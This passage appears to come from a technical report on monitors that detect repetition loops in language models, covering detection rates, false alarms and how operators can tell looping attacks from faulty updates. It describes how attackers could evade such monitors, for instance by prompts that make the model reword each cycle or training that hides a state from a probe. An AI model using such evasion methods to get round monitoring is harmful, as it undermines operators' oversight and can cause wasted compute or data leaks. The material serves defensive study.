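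Xie and colleagues argue that a model rarely escapes once it has begun to repeat itself. That holds for greedy decoding, where at least 80% of the parts after the cutting point closely matched earlier ones. At temperature 0.6, the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model was only 14% on a mathematics contest and 22% on another mathematics test. The classifier's accuracy on the contest also fell, from 90% under greedy decoding to 78%. At normal settings, a cut may therefore remove reasoning that was still making progress. Some responses also began to loop again after the cut.

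A monitor can still do less damage than a repetition penalty applied to every response, because it changes only the responses it flags. In the same study, a frequency penalty lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one mathematics test from 90.8% to 43.8%. The monitor's advantage shrinks as false alarms increase, and an early-warning detector that interrupts more than a quarter of normal responses loses much of it.

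Attackers who know that a filter looks for exact repeats can also adapt, by seeking a prompt that makes the model reword each cycle. OpenAI's first filter for repeated tokens missed repeated two-token strings. Detectors based on activations are harder to test from outside, but De Negri and colleagues cite evidence that further training can hide a harmful state from a probe. None of the tests described here let an attacker optimise prompts against the detector, so their detection rates do not apply to attackers who know how it works.

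A monitor can miss some attacks that waste computation and still be useful. An attacker who avoids it still faces the length limit, and one who triggers it after 1,000 tokens of looping wastes about a thirtieth of the tokens that a 30,000-token limit would allow. Missing a leak is more serious, because a single response can disclose private information. A service concerned about leaks would therefore need output matching and limits on suspicious prompts in addition to any degeneration monitor.

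Repetition loops can have several causes, so a detector trained on one kind of loop may miss another. The large differences between models and between subjects are consistent with this. Running a text check alongside a probe is a reasonable precaution, because the text check detects repetition whatever its cause and takes almost no compute. If the operator acts only when both agree, false alarms will be less frequent, but the operator will have to wait for the text to repeat before acting on a warning from the probe.

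### Detecting a loop and diagnosing an attack

A correct loop alarm shows that the model is repeating itself, but not that anyone intended it to. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 0.5% of harmless requests cause loops, and 100 requests are successful looping attacks. A perfect loop detector would raise about 5,100 alarms a day, and only about 2% of them would involve an attack.

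An operator can reasonably stop the response in all 5,100 cases, because nobody benefits from an endless loop. But most of those users may have submitted a long division or a scanned table, so the operator would also need evidence about the request before blocking a sender, such as a meaningless string added to an ordinary question, or one account sending many variations of a prompt that loops.

The timing of the alarms and the accounts they come from can also help distinguish a faulty update from an attack. If loops increase across many unrelated accounts just after a software update, the operator should suspect the update first, since an update that compresses the model's weights can be enough to cause loops. If the increase comes from a few new accounts while the rate for everyone else stays the same, an attack is more likely.
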